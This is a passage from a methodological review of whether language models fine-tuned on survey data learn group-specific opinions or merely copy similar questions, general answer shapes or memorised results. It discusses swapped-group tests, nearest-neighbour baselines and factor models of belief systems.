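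The loss was greater for attitudes than for facts about people's lives. On the Pew questions, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as views on what the government should do. For religious groups, the differences in circumstances had 63% of their real size, while the typical difference in attitudes disappeared and some were reversed. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models put atheists higher. A model could therefore make a group-specific gain by learning how rich or old a group's members are while knowing little about their values. Cao and colleagues' control wouldn't distinguish such a gain from one based on values, though their new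 political questions are mostly about opinions and behaviour.

A model that gives flattened answers may still hold information about how groups differ. *Readable, Faithful, Used*, by the independent researcher Robbani (2026), examined Mistral-7B, a base model from 2023, without fine-tuning. The 169 groups were combinations of two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. Robbani compared the distances between the model's internal representations of the groups with the distances between the groups' answers in Pew surveys. At the best locations in the network, the correlation reached about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, but was much weaker for combinations of race and religion. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's error by less than 2%. If larger models are similar, fine-tuning could produce group-specific gains by using information that is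 already there, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Robbani's study also shows that forecasts can become much more accurate without distinguishing any better between groups. A simple linear model, trained to read forecasts from the network's internal activations, came 22 to 30% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But when Robbani ranked the groups on each question by their predicted opinions, the ranking had almost no correlation with the real one (at most 0.07, against a ceiling of more than 0.8). For groups defined by age and party, the distance from the survey was 0.300 for the model's own answers, 0.211 for the linear model, and 0.133 for the other groups' average answer to the same question. That average isn't available for a question nobody has answered, but it shows how accurate a forecast can be without any information specific to the group.

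### The test on Pew questions

Cao and colleagues also tested two of their fine-tuned models on Pew Global Attitudes questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They used one set of ten countries that were in training and another of the eleven medium-GDP countries.

| Model and countries | 1−JSD, untuned | 1−JSD, tuned | Top answer correct, untuned | Top answer correct, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, training countries | 0.690 | 0.725 | 36.0% | 44.2% |
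| Vicuna-7B, new countries | 0.668 | 0.709 | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training countries | 0.617 | 0.767 | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, new countries | 0.613 | 0.755 | 44.6% | 56.8% |

The gains carried over to another institution's questionnaire and were about as large for new countries as for those in training. Llama's predicted distributions improved far more than Vicuna's, as they had on the World Values Survey, where nearly all of Llama's extra improvement was general rather than country-specific. The models also got the top answer right more often, so they did more than flatten their distributions, which can't change which answer comes first. But they could have done this by learning which answers are popular everywhere. Cao and colleagues did not swap the countries in this test, so we don't know how much of the improvement is country-specific. Suh and colleagues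 varied the American group named in the prompt, but their test doesn't measure how much of the improvement is group-specific.

### Training on the differences between groups

If ordinary fine-tuning mostly improves the general shape of the answers, one remedy is to train the model on the differences between groups. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) do this in a second stage of training in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They argue that a language model may be unable to predict how many people like sports cars, but may still predict correctly that young people like them more than middle-aged people do.

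The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on each group's response distribution, where a group is a combination of traits, such as women over 60 in rural Germany. The second stage compares the model's forecasts for pairs of groups that differ in only one trait, such as living in the country or in a city. It measures the shift between the two forecasts at matching points of each distribution (the answer of the person at the 10th percentile, the 20th and so on) and pools this shift over all pairs that differ in the same way. It then applies the pooled shift to the larger group's forecast and trains the model to give the result as its forecast for the smaller group. Only the smaller group's forecast is adjusted, because its survey data are noisier.

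The idea relies on a trait having a similar effect whatever a person's other traits are. Huang and colleagues prove that, if each trait multiplies the probability of each answer by its own factor, the shift in one pair of groups gives the exact answer for another:

P(c | x₁, d₂) ∝ P(c | x₀, d₂) × P(c | x₁, d₁) / P(c | x₀, d₁)

Here c is an answer, x₀ and x₁ are two values of one trait, and d₁ and d₂ are two combinations of the other traits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of young city dwellers, 40% of young rural people and 50% of old city dwellers answer yes. For old rural people, the formula gives weights of 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.333 for yes and 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 0.75 for no, so it predicts that 31% will say yes. If living in the country affected only young people's opinions, this prediction would be wrong. The proof also assumes that the true distributions are known, and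 it applies to this formula, not to the percentile shifts used in training.

Most of the study's results don't involve new questions. In its main experiment, the team trained models on the answers of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and predicted how everyone in the survey had answered the same question. They used 20 questions from each of five datasets, including the European Social Survey and the Chinese General Social Survey. Using the sample's answers directly gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, lowered it to 0.121, and the second stage lowered it to 0.106. The most prominent claim made for the method, that it reduces the survey data needed by 53 to 69%, comes from this setting. The result is useful for small surveys, but it concerns smoothing a noisy sample and can't show that a model predicts answers to questions it hasn't seen.

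A smaller experiment does use new questions. It takes over Cao and colleagues' data and split, including the 61 political questions.

| Llama-3-8B, 1−JSD | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| Trained questions, African countries | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.783 |

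On new questions in the training countries, the second stage added 0.023, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning had, but it added less in new countries. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model learned its shifts from the training countries, and other countries may differ in other ways. That would fit a group-specific gain, since a better general shape should help in new countries too.

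There is reason to doubt the comparison. The results for the untuned models and for ordinary fine-tuning exactly match Cao and colleagues' published figures, so the team seems to have copied them. The model is labelled Llama-3-8B in both studies, but the baselines labelled Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B are identical to Cao and colleagues' results for Distil-Qwen-7B and Distil-Qwen-32B, which are different models. The apparent improvement for Qwen could therefore come from using a newer model.

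Even in the Llama comparison, the methods differ in more than the second stage, because Huang and colleagues trained only the last block of the network and its output layer, while Cao and colleagues used LoRA. With the 4B Qwen model, this choice alone changed the Wasserstein distance from 0.064 to 0.058. It's also unclear how the method pools shifts in this dataset, where the country is a group's only trait and any two countries form a pair.

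Huang and colleagues did not test their models on prompts that named the wrong country. The second stage, which trains on differences between groups, should make forecasts depend more on the group, but it could also have improved the general shape of the answers, for example by smoothing out noise. Swapping the countries in the same prompts, and comparing the results with those of a model trained without country names, would show how much of the extra 0.023 is specific to the country.

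## Can overlap between training and test questions explain the gains?

The swapped-country test shows how much a forecast depends on the group named in the prompt, but not why. Suppose a model trains on Democrats' and Republicans' answers to one question about gun laws and copies them to another. Its forecast will be more accurate with the right party in the prompt than with the wrong one, so the copying will appear in the test as a group-specific gain. Copying can be useful to a pollster, but it requires no information about the parties beyond the answers in the training data.

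### Four kinds of overlap

Overlap is greatest when pollsters repeat a question word for word. The Baltimore Area Survey, which covers Baltimore City and Baltimore County, asked the same six questions about transport problems, such as having to reschedule appointments, every year from 2023 to 2026. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, researchers prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to answer the 2026 survey as each of 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025. Each prompt included the person's earlier answers, and the model repeated their answers to the six transport questions every time.

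A few repeated questions can make a forecast look much better. The rank correlation between the predicted and real average answers was 0.71 on the study's main set of 22 questions, and 0.86 with the six transport questions included. Copying the 2025 answers worked for the transport questions because people's answers had barely changed. It failed for a question about whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours. In 2025, 64% said they had, and the model again repeated the 2025 answers, but in 2026 the figure was 37.5%.

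A paraphrase asks about the same thing in other words. For example, Pew and the General Social Survey both ask about confidence in the military. The General Social Survey asks about the people running the military and offers the answers "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any". A model trained on Pew's version could use what it learned about which groups have more confidence, but it would have to fit their answers to a different scale.

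Answers to different questions on the same topic can be almost as easy to copy. Two of SubPOP's training questions ask how well the designers of artificial intelligence programs take into account the experiences and views of Asian adults in one case and Hispanic adults in the other. Suh and colleagues print the figures for white respondents in a sample prompt.

| White respondents' answers | About Asian adults | About Hispanic adults |
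|---|---|---|
| Very well | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Somewhat well | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Not too well | 13.8% | 20.3% |
| Not at all well | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Not sure | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Refused | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Using the first question's answer distribution as the prediction for the second would put only 8.6% of respondents on the wrong answer. Both questions are in SubPOP's training set, so this pair doesn't affect its results, but a random split of a survey would often put one question from such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

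The loosest overlap is between topics that divide people by party. Democrats and Republicans disagree about both guns and climate change, and one of SubPOP's training waves is about climate change. A model could learn from the climate questions which party tends to favour regulation and apply this to guns. Comparing the wording of the questions wouldn't reveal this connection. It is also debatable whether this should count as overlap, because a test on new topics should partly measure whether a model knows how a party's views on one issue relate to its views on another.

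### The search for duplicates

Suh and colleagues checked whether SubPOP's training questions also appear in OpinionQA. They used an OpenAI model to turn the text of each question into an embedding, then compared the two sets of embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The 3,229 training questions and about 500 test questions form about 1.6 million pairs. The team inspected pairs that scored between 0.8 and 1 and found that a threshold of 0.87 caught every pair of questions with the same meaning. They deliberately set the threshold low, so it also catches some pairs that are only similar.

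The team doesn't report how many pairs scored above 0.87 or whether it removed them. Duplicates aren't among its stated reasons for excluding questions.

The team's list of waves adds up to exactly 3,229 training questions and 494 test questions. If the list is accurate, the team removed at most six of OpinionQA's 500 questions, possibly for reasons other than duplication. The counts don't show how many duplicates, if any, it removed from the training set before arriving at 3,229. Anyone could repeat the team's check for duplicates on the released data, but until someone does, repeated questions remain a possible source of SubPOP's gains on OpinionQA. The team describes no such check for the General Social Survey questions.

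### Guns, gender and privacy

Removing duplicates would still leave training and test questions on the same topic. If this overlap explains the gains, the model should improve most on test waves whose topic also appears in training. The wave names allow a rough comparison.

Four of the 14 test waves have no obvious counterpart in training: guns; community types and sexual harassment; biomedical and food issues; and views of America in 2050. Six have a clear counterpart. For example, a test wave and a training wave are both named "gender and leadership". The other five are about race, privacy, families, global attitudes and political typology. The remaining four (views on gender, trust in science, misinformation and economic inequality) are hard to classify because some training waves cover related subjects.

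The table averages the Wasserstein distances that Suh and colleagues report for each wave, before and after fine-tuning, with the reduction in brackets. It leaves out Llama-3-70B because that model's figures by wave are unreliable.

| Topic in training? | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (4 waves) | 0.167 → 0.113 (33%) | 0.166 → 0.099 (40%) | 0.146 → 0.100 (32%) |
| Yes (6 waves) | 0.175 → 0.107 (39%) | 0.170 → 0.105 (38%) | 0.156 → 0.097 (38%) |
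| Unclear (4 waves) | 0.166 → 0.084 (49%) | 0.163 → 0.091 (45%) | 0.139 → 0.079 (43%) |

A matching topic made little difference to the gains. Llama-2-13B improved slightly more on the four waves without a matching topic. Counting every wave with an unclear match as matched raises the average reduction for matched waves to between 40 and 43%, but the reduction for unmatched waves is still at least three quarters as large.

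The results for individual waves don't fit the copying explanation well either. The training set has 70 questions from a wave on gender and leadership, but the distance on the test wave of the same name fell by only 31 to 39%, depending on the model, compared with 44 to 46% for views of America in 2050. The privacy and surveillance results fit even less well, because two of the three models improved by less than 10% even though SubPOP includes 59 training questions from a wave called "Americans and their data".

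The results on guns and trust in science fit the overlap explanation better. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B improved by 24% and 26% on guns, less than on the average wave. All three models improved most or nearly most on trust in science, by 54 to 67%, and one training wave covers COVID-19, scientists and religion. If Pew repeated some of its questions about scientists in that wave, the models may have copied the answers. But the gun wave may instead be difficult because it asks questions such as whether having a gun collection is a major reason for owning a gun, and a model can't infer much about that from a group's general political views.

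Each category has only a few waves, and a wave's name doesn't always show what its questions are about. The training set includes about ten waves of general political questions, and some of those questions may be about guns. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that questions on the same topic aren't the main source of SubPOP's gains. It doesn't show that the models learned about the groups, because learning how survey answers are usually distributed would also help about equally on every topic.

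### Forecasts from similar questions

A more direct test for copying is to compare the fine-tuned model with a baseline that only copies. For each test question, the baseline finds the most similar training question and uses the group's answers to that question as its forecast. A fine-tuned model that can't beat this baseline may have learned little more than which questions are alike.

Cao and colleagues include such a baseline, which uses embeddings from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to find the single most similar combination of question and country in the training data. On new political questions in the training countries, the baseline had a 1−JSD score of 0.381. Llama-3-8B scored 0.749 without fine-tuning and 0.770 with it.

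The baseline probably didn't work as intended, which weakens this evidence against copying. It scored only 0.518 for the African countries on questions used in training. For these questions, a good search would find another country's answers to the same question, such as Jordan's when predicting Egypt's. Fine-tuned models given the wrong country's name scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the same test, so another country's real answers should score much higher than 0.518.

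The baseline's score may be implausible because all the prompts share much of their wording, which could lead the search to the wrong question. The baseline may also copy answers between questions with different numbers of options. Cao and colleagues' country-average baseline had an equally implausible score on this test, so the two baselines may share an error.

For each test question, Suh and colleagues found the five training questions with the most similar embeddings and put them in the prompt with the group's answers. The untuned models mostly did worse with these examples than without them. For example, Llama-3-70B's distance on OpinionQA rose from 0.138 to 0.166.

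This doesn't rule out copying, because the answer format also changed. Without examples, Suh and colleagues read the forecast from the model's probabilities for the answer letters. With examples, the model had to write the percentages in JSON, a structured text format. The team acknowledges that this format may partly explain the result.

Cao and colleagues' results support that suspicion. They asked two versions of Llama-3-8B to write their forecasts in JSON, without giving them any examples. The base model's average 1−JSD score fell from 0.765 to 0.709, while the Instruct version's rose from 0.613 to 0.738. SubPOP's models are all base models, so the JSON format may have cancelled out any benefit from the examples.

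The examples may also have been poor. The sample prompt in Suh and colleagues' paper is for a test question on how well Hispanics and Asians get along. Of its three training questions, the one with the highest similarity score is about artificial intelligence and the views of Hispanic adults, the question to which half of white respondents answered "not sure". Those answers are little help in predicting responses to the test question. The search probably matched the words "how well" and "Hispanic". The example suggests that this test question had no near-duplicate in training, because a near-duplicate should have ranked first.

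We also can't infer from a failed prompt what happens in fine-tuning. An untuned model may be unable to use five lists of percentages, but fine-tuning on thousands of questions could teach it to combine the answers to many related ones. A simpler test would have been to average the five neighbours' distributions directly, without a language model.

### When a similarity baseline works

The Baltimore study's nearest-question baseline is competitive with the model on some measures. It matches each 2026 question to the most similar of 135 questions from 2025 by counting shared words, giving rare words more weight. The table shows how well each method ranked the 22 new questions, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

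| Rank correlation with the 2026 answers | Untuned GPT-4.1 | Nearest 2025 question |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.35 |

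GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the nearest-question baseline at predicting average answers and the difference between city and county residents. Its predicted averages had a correlation of only 0.37 with the baseline's, so it wasn't just repeating the answers to the nearest question. But the baseline is crude. It matched questions about how often people walk, cycle, drive or take public transit to one about how often they attend religious services.

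The result for variance matters most for fine-tuning, because ranking questions by variance was the most consistent advantage of the two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. Their correlations were 0.44 and 0.43, but the baseline, which reuses the variance of a similar question, did about as well at 0.43. The comparison is imprecise because it covers only 22 questions, but it shows why a study needs this kind of baseline before concluding that fine-tuning helps a model understand new questions.

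In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) found that how much a language model improves on a similarity baseline depends on the survey. They used two surveys, one about automated vehicles and one about light electric vehicles. They gave three untuned models some of a person's answers and asked them to predict the rest. The baseline turned each possible answer into a sentence and chose the one whose embedding was closest to that of an answer the person had already given.

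All three models beat the baseline on automated vehicles, whether they were given 20, 50 or 80% of a person's answers. On light electric vehicles, none did when given only 20%, or about four answers. When given half, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the baseline, but Mistral 4 Small did not. Current models can fail to beat a simple measure of similarity when they have little information about a person, though these results concern individuals and don't involve fine-tuning.

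A survey forecast can still be useful when a similarity baseline performs well. People tend to answer related questions in related ways, so similar wording helps predict their opinions. But the baseline's performance does show that a forecast can be accurate without using any information about why people hold those opinions.

### What the models saw in pretraining

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have done better on automated vehicles because their training data could include that dataset, which is publicly available. The light electric vehicle data are not online. Automated vehicles are also more widely studied, so the training data may have contained more information about them in general. Comparing two surveys can't separate these explanations.

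The same problem affects SubPOP and Cao and colleagues' study, since their test questions come from published surveys. The untuned Llama 2 models barely beat a uniform guess, so if they had memorised the published figures, the prompt did not get them to recall those figures. Fine-tuning might, and the resulting gains would look the same as gains from learning to predict new answers.

The General Social Survey results provide some evidence against this explanation. The Llama 2 base models can't have memorised the exact 2022 results that Suh and colleagues used, because Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for their pretraining data and NORC published the survey in 2023. Fine-tuning still helped these models slightly more on that survey than on the older OpinionQA questions, so recalling the exact results can't explain the gains. However, NORC has run the survey since 1972 and repeats many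 of its questions. The models could have seen earlier answers, which could help them predict the 2022 ones because opinions on many subjects change slowly. In Baltimore, 44 repeated questions ranked by average answer came in almost the same order in 2025 and 2026 (correlation 0.98).

The Baltimore study is a stricter test because its researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before anyone had answered the survey. Earlier prospective tests used unpublished experiments, or new answers to existing questions. In the Baltimore survey, nine of the 22 questions and their answer scales were new, and three more questions had a new scale. The other ten had appeared in the 2024 survey, and the model had also been given 2025 answers to one of them, the question about open windows.

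GPT-4.1's correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80 when those ten questions were removed, though it should have fallen if the model had relied on published results. On all 22 questions, GPT-4.1 also predicted which ones would divide city and county residents almost as well as one half of the respondents predicted the other half (0.82 against 0.88). Language models can therefore predict some group differences on questions whose answers they cannot have memorised.

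The study gives much less support to fine-tuning. The tuned models predicted differences by race and employment about as well as the untuned one. For ideology, the model tuned on 2024 data scored 0.54, but the one tuned on 2025 data scored only 0.11. Each was trained on answers from just 85 people in one metropolitan area. SubPOP's training set covers far more questions and people, but nobody appears to have taken a model trained at that scale and tested it on questions written after its cutoff.

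### Error and distance from the training questions

If a model is accurate because it copies answers from similar training questions, its errors should grow as test questions become less like the training questions. No study of a model fine-tuned on survey answers appears to have plotted error against similarity, although Suh and colleagues had both measurements.

The Baltimore study lists each question's similarity to a 2025 question and its real and predicted averages, which allows a rough check of whether untuned GPT-4.1 is more accurate on more similar questions. Its median error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.06 for the eleven most similar questions and 0.08 for the other eleven. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and error is only 0.15, or 0.26 without the question about open windows, which the model had copied. With so few questions, neither correlation is clearly different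 from zero.

Some of the questions least similar to the 2025 ones were among the easiest to predict. The question on how much local businesses influence the sense of community had a similarity of 0.05 to its nearest 2025 question, but the predicted average matched the real one to two decimal places. The question on where people would prefer to live in three years had a similarity of 0.07 and an error of 0.30. The number of shared words doesn't measure how useful the earlier answers are for predicting the new one, so a better plot would use embeddings and many more questions.

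### Testing for copying directly

A test of copying needs a better nearest-neighbour baseline than those published so far. For each group, it could average the group's answers to several similar training questions:

forecast = Σ wⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the group's response distribution for training question j, and the weights wⱼ add up to one and are larger for more similar questions. The baseline should use only questions with the same answer scale, and researchers should check which way the scale runs. Questions about making gun laws stricter and making them looser have similar embeddings, but copying the answers from one to the other would reverse the parties' positions. Researchers could choose the number of neighbours using a separate set of questions.

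Researchers could then retrain the model several times, each time using a lower similarity threshold, such as 0.87, 0.75 and 0.60, and removing training questions that are more similar to the test questions than that. Less training data can also reduce accuracy, so each version needs a comparison model trained after removing the same number of questions at random. SubPOP's models achieved most of their improvement with a quarter of the data, so random removal should reduce accuracy fairly little. If removing similar questions reduced it much more, that would suggest the model depends on overlap.

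A split by topic should classify individual questions instead of whole survey waves. To test predictions about guns, researchers would have to remove every gun question from the training data, including those in general political surveys. In a separate run, they could also remove topics with a similar party divide, such as climate change, to measure how much of the model's knowledge about the parties carries over from those topics.

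If researchers split the questions by date, the test questions should first appear after the base model's training cutoff, and researchers should register the model's predictions before the survey begins. They would also need to check that the questions aren't paraphrases of ones in older published surveys. Testing the untuned model on the same questions would show whether fine-tuning adds anything.

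The most important result in all three splits is the fine-tuned model's lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline, measured with both the right and the wrong group in the prompt. If the lead disappears when similar questions are removed from the training data, the model was probably copying answers from those questions. If the lead remains but is the same for the wrong group, the model has probably learned how people answer surveys in general. Only a lead that remains on dissimilar questions, new topics and new surveys, and that shrinks when the prompt names the wrong group, would show that the model has learned something about groups that applies beyond its training questions.

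## What would distinguish a learned framework from learned correlations?

Even a model that passed all these tests might have learned only a long list of associations, such as that Republicans tend to favour gun rights and oppose carbon taxes. Or it might have learned a framework, a few commitments from which such opinions follow. Political scientists have long debated the same question about people.

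### What holds opinions together

Much of that argument goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which described a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by "constraint". Static constraint is how well one attitude predicts another. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, for example, probably also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude would require a change in others.

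By this definition, a model that predicts a group's answers to new questions from its other answers has captured some static constraint. Converse thought this predictability revealed little about why the attitudes go together. Logic explains only a small part of the constraint. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance, yet Americans who wanted more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. A general principle, such as the survival of the fittest, sometimes ties many opinions together, but Converse considered most constraint social. People in the same position share interests, and a few thinkers assemble packages of opinions that others adopt whole, so someone can learn "what goes with what" without learning why.

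The Shakers, an American religious sect, show how hard it can be to deduce some of a group's beliefs and practices from the others. They practised celibacy, dressed plainly, shared property and withdrew from politics. They also prized technology and built an early washing machine, although a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to distrust it.

Converse also examined how Americans talked about parties and candidates in long interviews from the 1950s. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative. Another 9% mentioned one but used it little or didn't clearly understand it. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by which kinds of people they would help or hurt. The rest talked about good and bad times or a single policy, or said nothing about policy. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men like him, but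 he wanted private business to run housing and electric power.

Later researchers disputed whether opinions had as little structure as Converse found. Some reported that Americans' opinions had become more constrained since the 1950s, and others replied that the survey's questions had changed. Still others argued that citizens do reason from core values. Coppock and Green (2022) questioned whether even political elites have belief systems in the full sense. The elites they studied showed static constraint but no dynamic constraint. A further experiment suggested that this may be because people are more likely to scold elites for inconsistent positions. If so, even highly predictable opinions need not come from a framework that anyone holds.

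A group's average answers can have more structure than its members' individual answers. Averaging over a thousand people removes most of what is peculiar to each, so a party's averages can form a consistent pattern across issues even if few members hold every position in it. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used survey averages to place countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. A single scale would miss that the United States usually lies near Western Europe on self-expression but is more traditional, and that Russia is fairly secular but lies towards survival.

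### A simple model of a group's answers

With one axis, the model is

p_gq = b_q + θ_g λ_q + ε_gq

Here p_gq is the percentage of group g that agrees with statement q, and b_q is the statement's base rate, meaning the percentage that agrees in a group at the middle of the axis. θ_g is the group's position on the axis. λ_q is the statement's loading, which measures how strongly and in which direction it divides the groups, and ε_gq is noise. The table shows an invented example without noise, with group A at +1 and group B at −1.

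| Statement | Base rate | Loading | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun laws should be stricter | 55 | +25 | 80% | 30% |
| The government should extend the border wall | 45 | −30 | 15% | 75% |
| The government should spend more on roads | 70 | +2 | 72% | 68% |

Someone who sees both groups' answers can recover the other columns. The average of 80 and 30 is the base rate of 55, and half the difference is the loading of 25. (Putting the groups at +1 and −1 only fixes the scale.)

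Group A's answers alone don't allow this. The percentages 80, 15 and 72 fit the base rates and loadings in the table, but they fit equally well if they are themselves the base rates and A is at 0. Subtracting any number c from the group's position and adding cλ_q to each question's base rate leaves all the answers the same. More questions don't help, because each adds one percentage and two unknowns. Jo's model of the American public therefore can't show which of its forecasts reflect American values and which reflect statements that are popular everywhere.

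Two groups are enough to calculate the loadings but not to test the model, because six unknowns can always be chosen to fit six percentages exactly. A third group provides a test. If 65% of group C want stricter gun laws, its position is (65 − 55) / 25 = 0.4. The model predicts 45 − 0.4 × 30 = 33% for the wall and 71% for roads. If the actual figure for the wall is 66%, one axis isn't enough to explain the groups' answers.

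With many groups, the model has far fewer numbers than the data it describes. Surveying 22 groups on 500 statements gives 11,000 percentages. The model has 500 base rates, 500 loadings and 22 positions, but two of the positions only fix the scale, so it has to account for all the percentages with 1,020 numbers.

To predict a group's answer to a new statement, such as "Teachers should be allowed to carry guns at school", the forecaster needs the group's position and must also infer the base rate and the loading from the wording. Suppose the base rate is 45 and the loading is −28, so that 17% of A and 73% of B agree. A forecaster who gets the size of the loading right but the sign wrong would predict 73% for A and 17% for B.

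Unfortunately for anyone hoping to tell a framework from copying, a copying baseline has the same form. A weighted average of a group's answers to similar questions is, leaving out the noise,

Σ wⱼ p_gj = Σ wⱼ bⱼ + θ_g Σ wⱼ λⱼ

The baseline therefore gives the new statement the average base rate and the average loading of its neighbours. Its forecasts will be accurate, and will differ between groups, whenever similar questions divide the groups in similar ways. A model that has learned a framework should also predict the loading correctly when the neighbours' loadings are misleading, so the most informative tests use such cases.

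### Do the forecasts fit together?

The factor model also predicts how answers to different questions correlate across groups. Groups that agree more with one statement should also agree more with statements whose loadings have the same sign, and less with statements whose loadings have the opposite sign. A forecaster can predict the answers to each question fairly accurately and still get these correlations wrong.

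In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for a learned framework in OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the small language model Phi-3. Each was trained on Reddit posts from a forum associated with one group, such as Germans, conservatives or women. The researchers asked ten of these models 193 World Values Survey questions and sampled 500 answers to each question. For comparison, they prompted the original Phi-3 to answer as each group.

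The trained models' answer distributions were closer to the survey than the untuned model's for all ten groups, and closer than the prompted model's for eight of them. The trained models did less well at reproducing how answers to different questions varied together. The team calculated how each pair of the 175 questions with ordered answers correlated across the groups, both in the survey and in the models' answers, and compared the two sets of correlations. A perfect match would score 1.

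| | Between questions | Between topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Prompted as the group | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Real answers, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Training on a group's text thus brought single answers closer to the survey but left almost none of the structure between them. Williams and colleagues suggest that separate adapters may diverge, whereas one prompted model uses a shared representation of all the groups. SubPOP's models are also shared between groups and are trained directly on survey answers, so they might do better. The test is noisy because each correlation is calculated from only ten groups, some of which, such as men and women, differ little. But it requires only group-level forecasts, and nobody appears to have published results from it for a model fine-tuned on survey answers.

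The factor model also helps explain an odd result in Robbani's study of untuned Mistral-7B, where the internal distances between groups resembled the real ones but the ranking of groups on single questions was close to random. On an agree-or-disagree question without noise, the distance between groups i and j is |θᵢ − θⱼ| × |λ_q|. The average distance over many questions therefore depends on the groups' positions but not on the signs of the loadings, while the ranking on a single question does depend on the sign of its loading. Mistral may represent which groups are alike but not which way a given question divides them. Its own answers ranked the groups only slightly better than chance, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.11.

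A model's predicted answers can also be more strongly correlated with each other than the group's real answers are. A model that answers from a consistent ideology may therefore represent a group poorly if most of its members lack one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models as respondents to workplace questionnaires and found that scales distinct in the human answers merged into a single direction in the models' answers. The best model scored 0.81 for reproducing the correlations between questions, while a statistical model fitted without any language model scored 0.95. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that Shi and Haupt (2026) also found overly strong correlations in simulated philosophers' answers, and that training on pairs of better and worse answers only partly corrected this.

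Models that forecast only group percentages can't show how members' opinions on different questions are related. If half of a group supports one policy and half supports another, anywhere from none to half of its members may support both. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this by combining forecasts for single questions with simulated complete questionnaires. It reports better accuracy when predicting answers to several questions together, including held-out ones, and competitive accuracy on each question alone.

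### Groups with unusual combinations of views

Imagine a group in which 80% want stricter gun laws, like group A, and 75% want to extend the border wall, like group B. No position on a single axis fits both answers. A model that had learned only which views usually go together would probably forecast something near the middle, 55% and 45%, or answers closer to A's or B's on both issues. A model with a richer framework could use a few known answers to place the group on two axes, then predict its views on other subjects. The Shakers would have been a good test, as would any religious community that is conservative about the family but favours a large welfare state.

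No study seems to have selected groups for their unusual views and tested a survey-tuned model on them. Suh and colleagues tested groups missing from the training data, but these were mostly familiar categories such as age bands. Da Silva and colleagues' replication used combinations of traits rather than views, and an elderly, married, employed German may have ordinary opinions.

The closest evidence again comes from Robbani, and it isn't encouraging. Mistral's internal distances were least like the real ones for combinations of race and religion, where the prompt gives no political label. Robbani repeated the measurement on Qwen3-8B and on a version that other researchers had trained further to simulate human behaviour, with data that included ten billion tokens of behavioural data. For race and religion, the correlation was 0.29 before this training and 0.22 after, and neither was clearly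 better than chance.

A fair test would also include ordinary groups whose answers are equally far from the national average. Unusual groups tend to give unusual answers, so a model that predicts answers too similar across groups would do badly on them regardless of what it had learned about their views.

### When a question's topic and its side come apart

The statements about teachers carrying guns and stricter gun laws are close in topic, but their loadings have opposite signs. A model that copied answers from the nearest question would predict that 80% of A and 30% of B agree with the statement about teachers, but the invented figures are 17% and 73%. A model that inferred the loading from the statement's meaning would get the direction right. Pew's questions about legal and illegal access to guns are a real but milder example.

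The natural measure is to subtract the forecast for one group from the forecast for the other on each new question, then correlate the results with the real gaps. With positions of +1 and −1, the base rates cancel and each gap is twice the loading. The Baltimore study came close to this by ranking questions by the gap between conservatives and liberals, but the results from its two tuned models were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. The researchers did not select questions whose topic and side diverge, and nobody else seems to have done so with a fine-tuned model.

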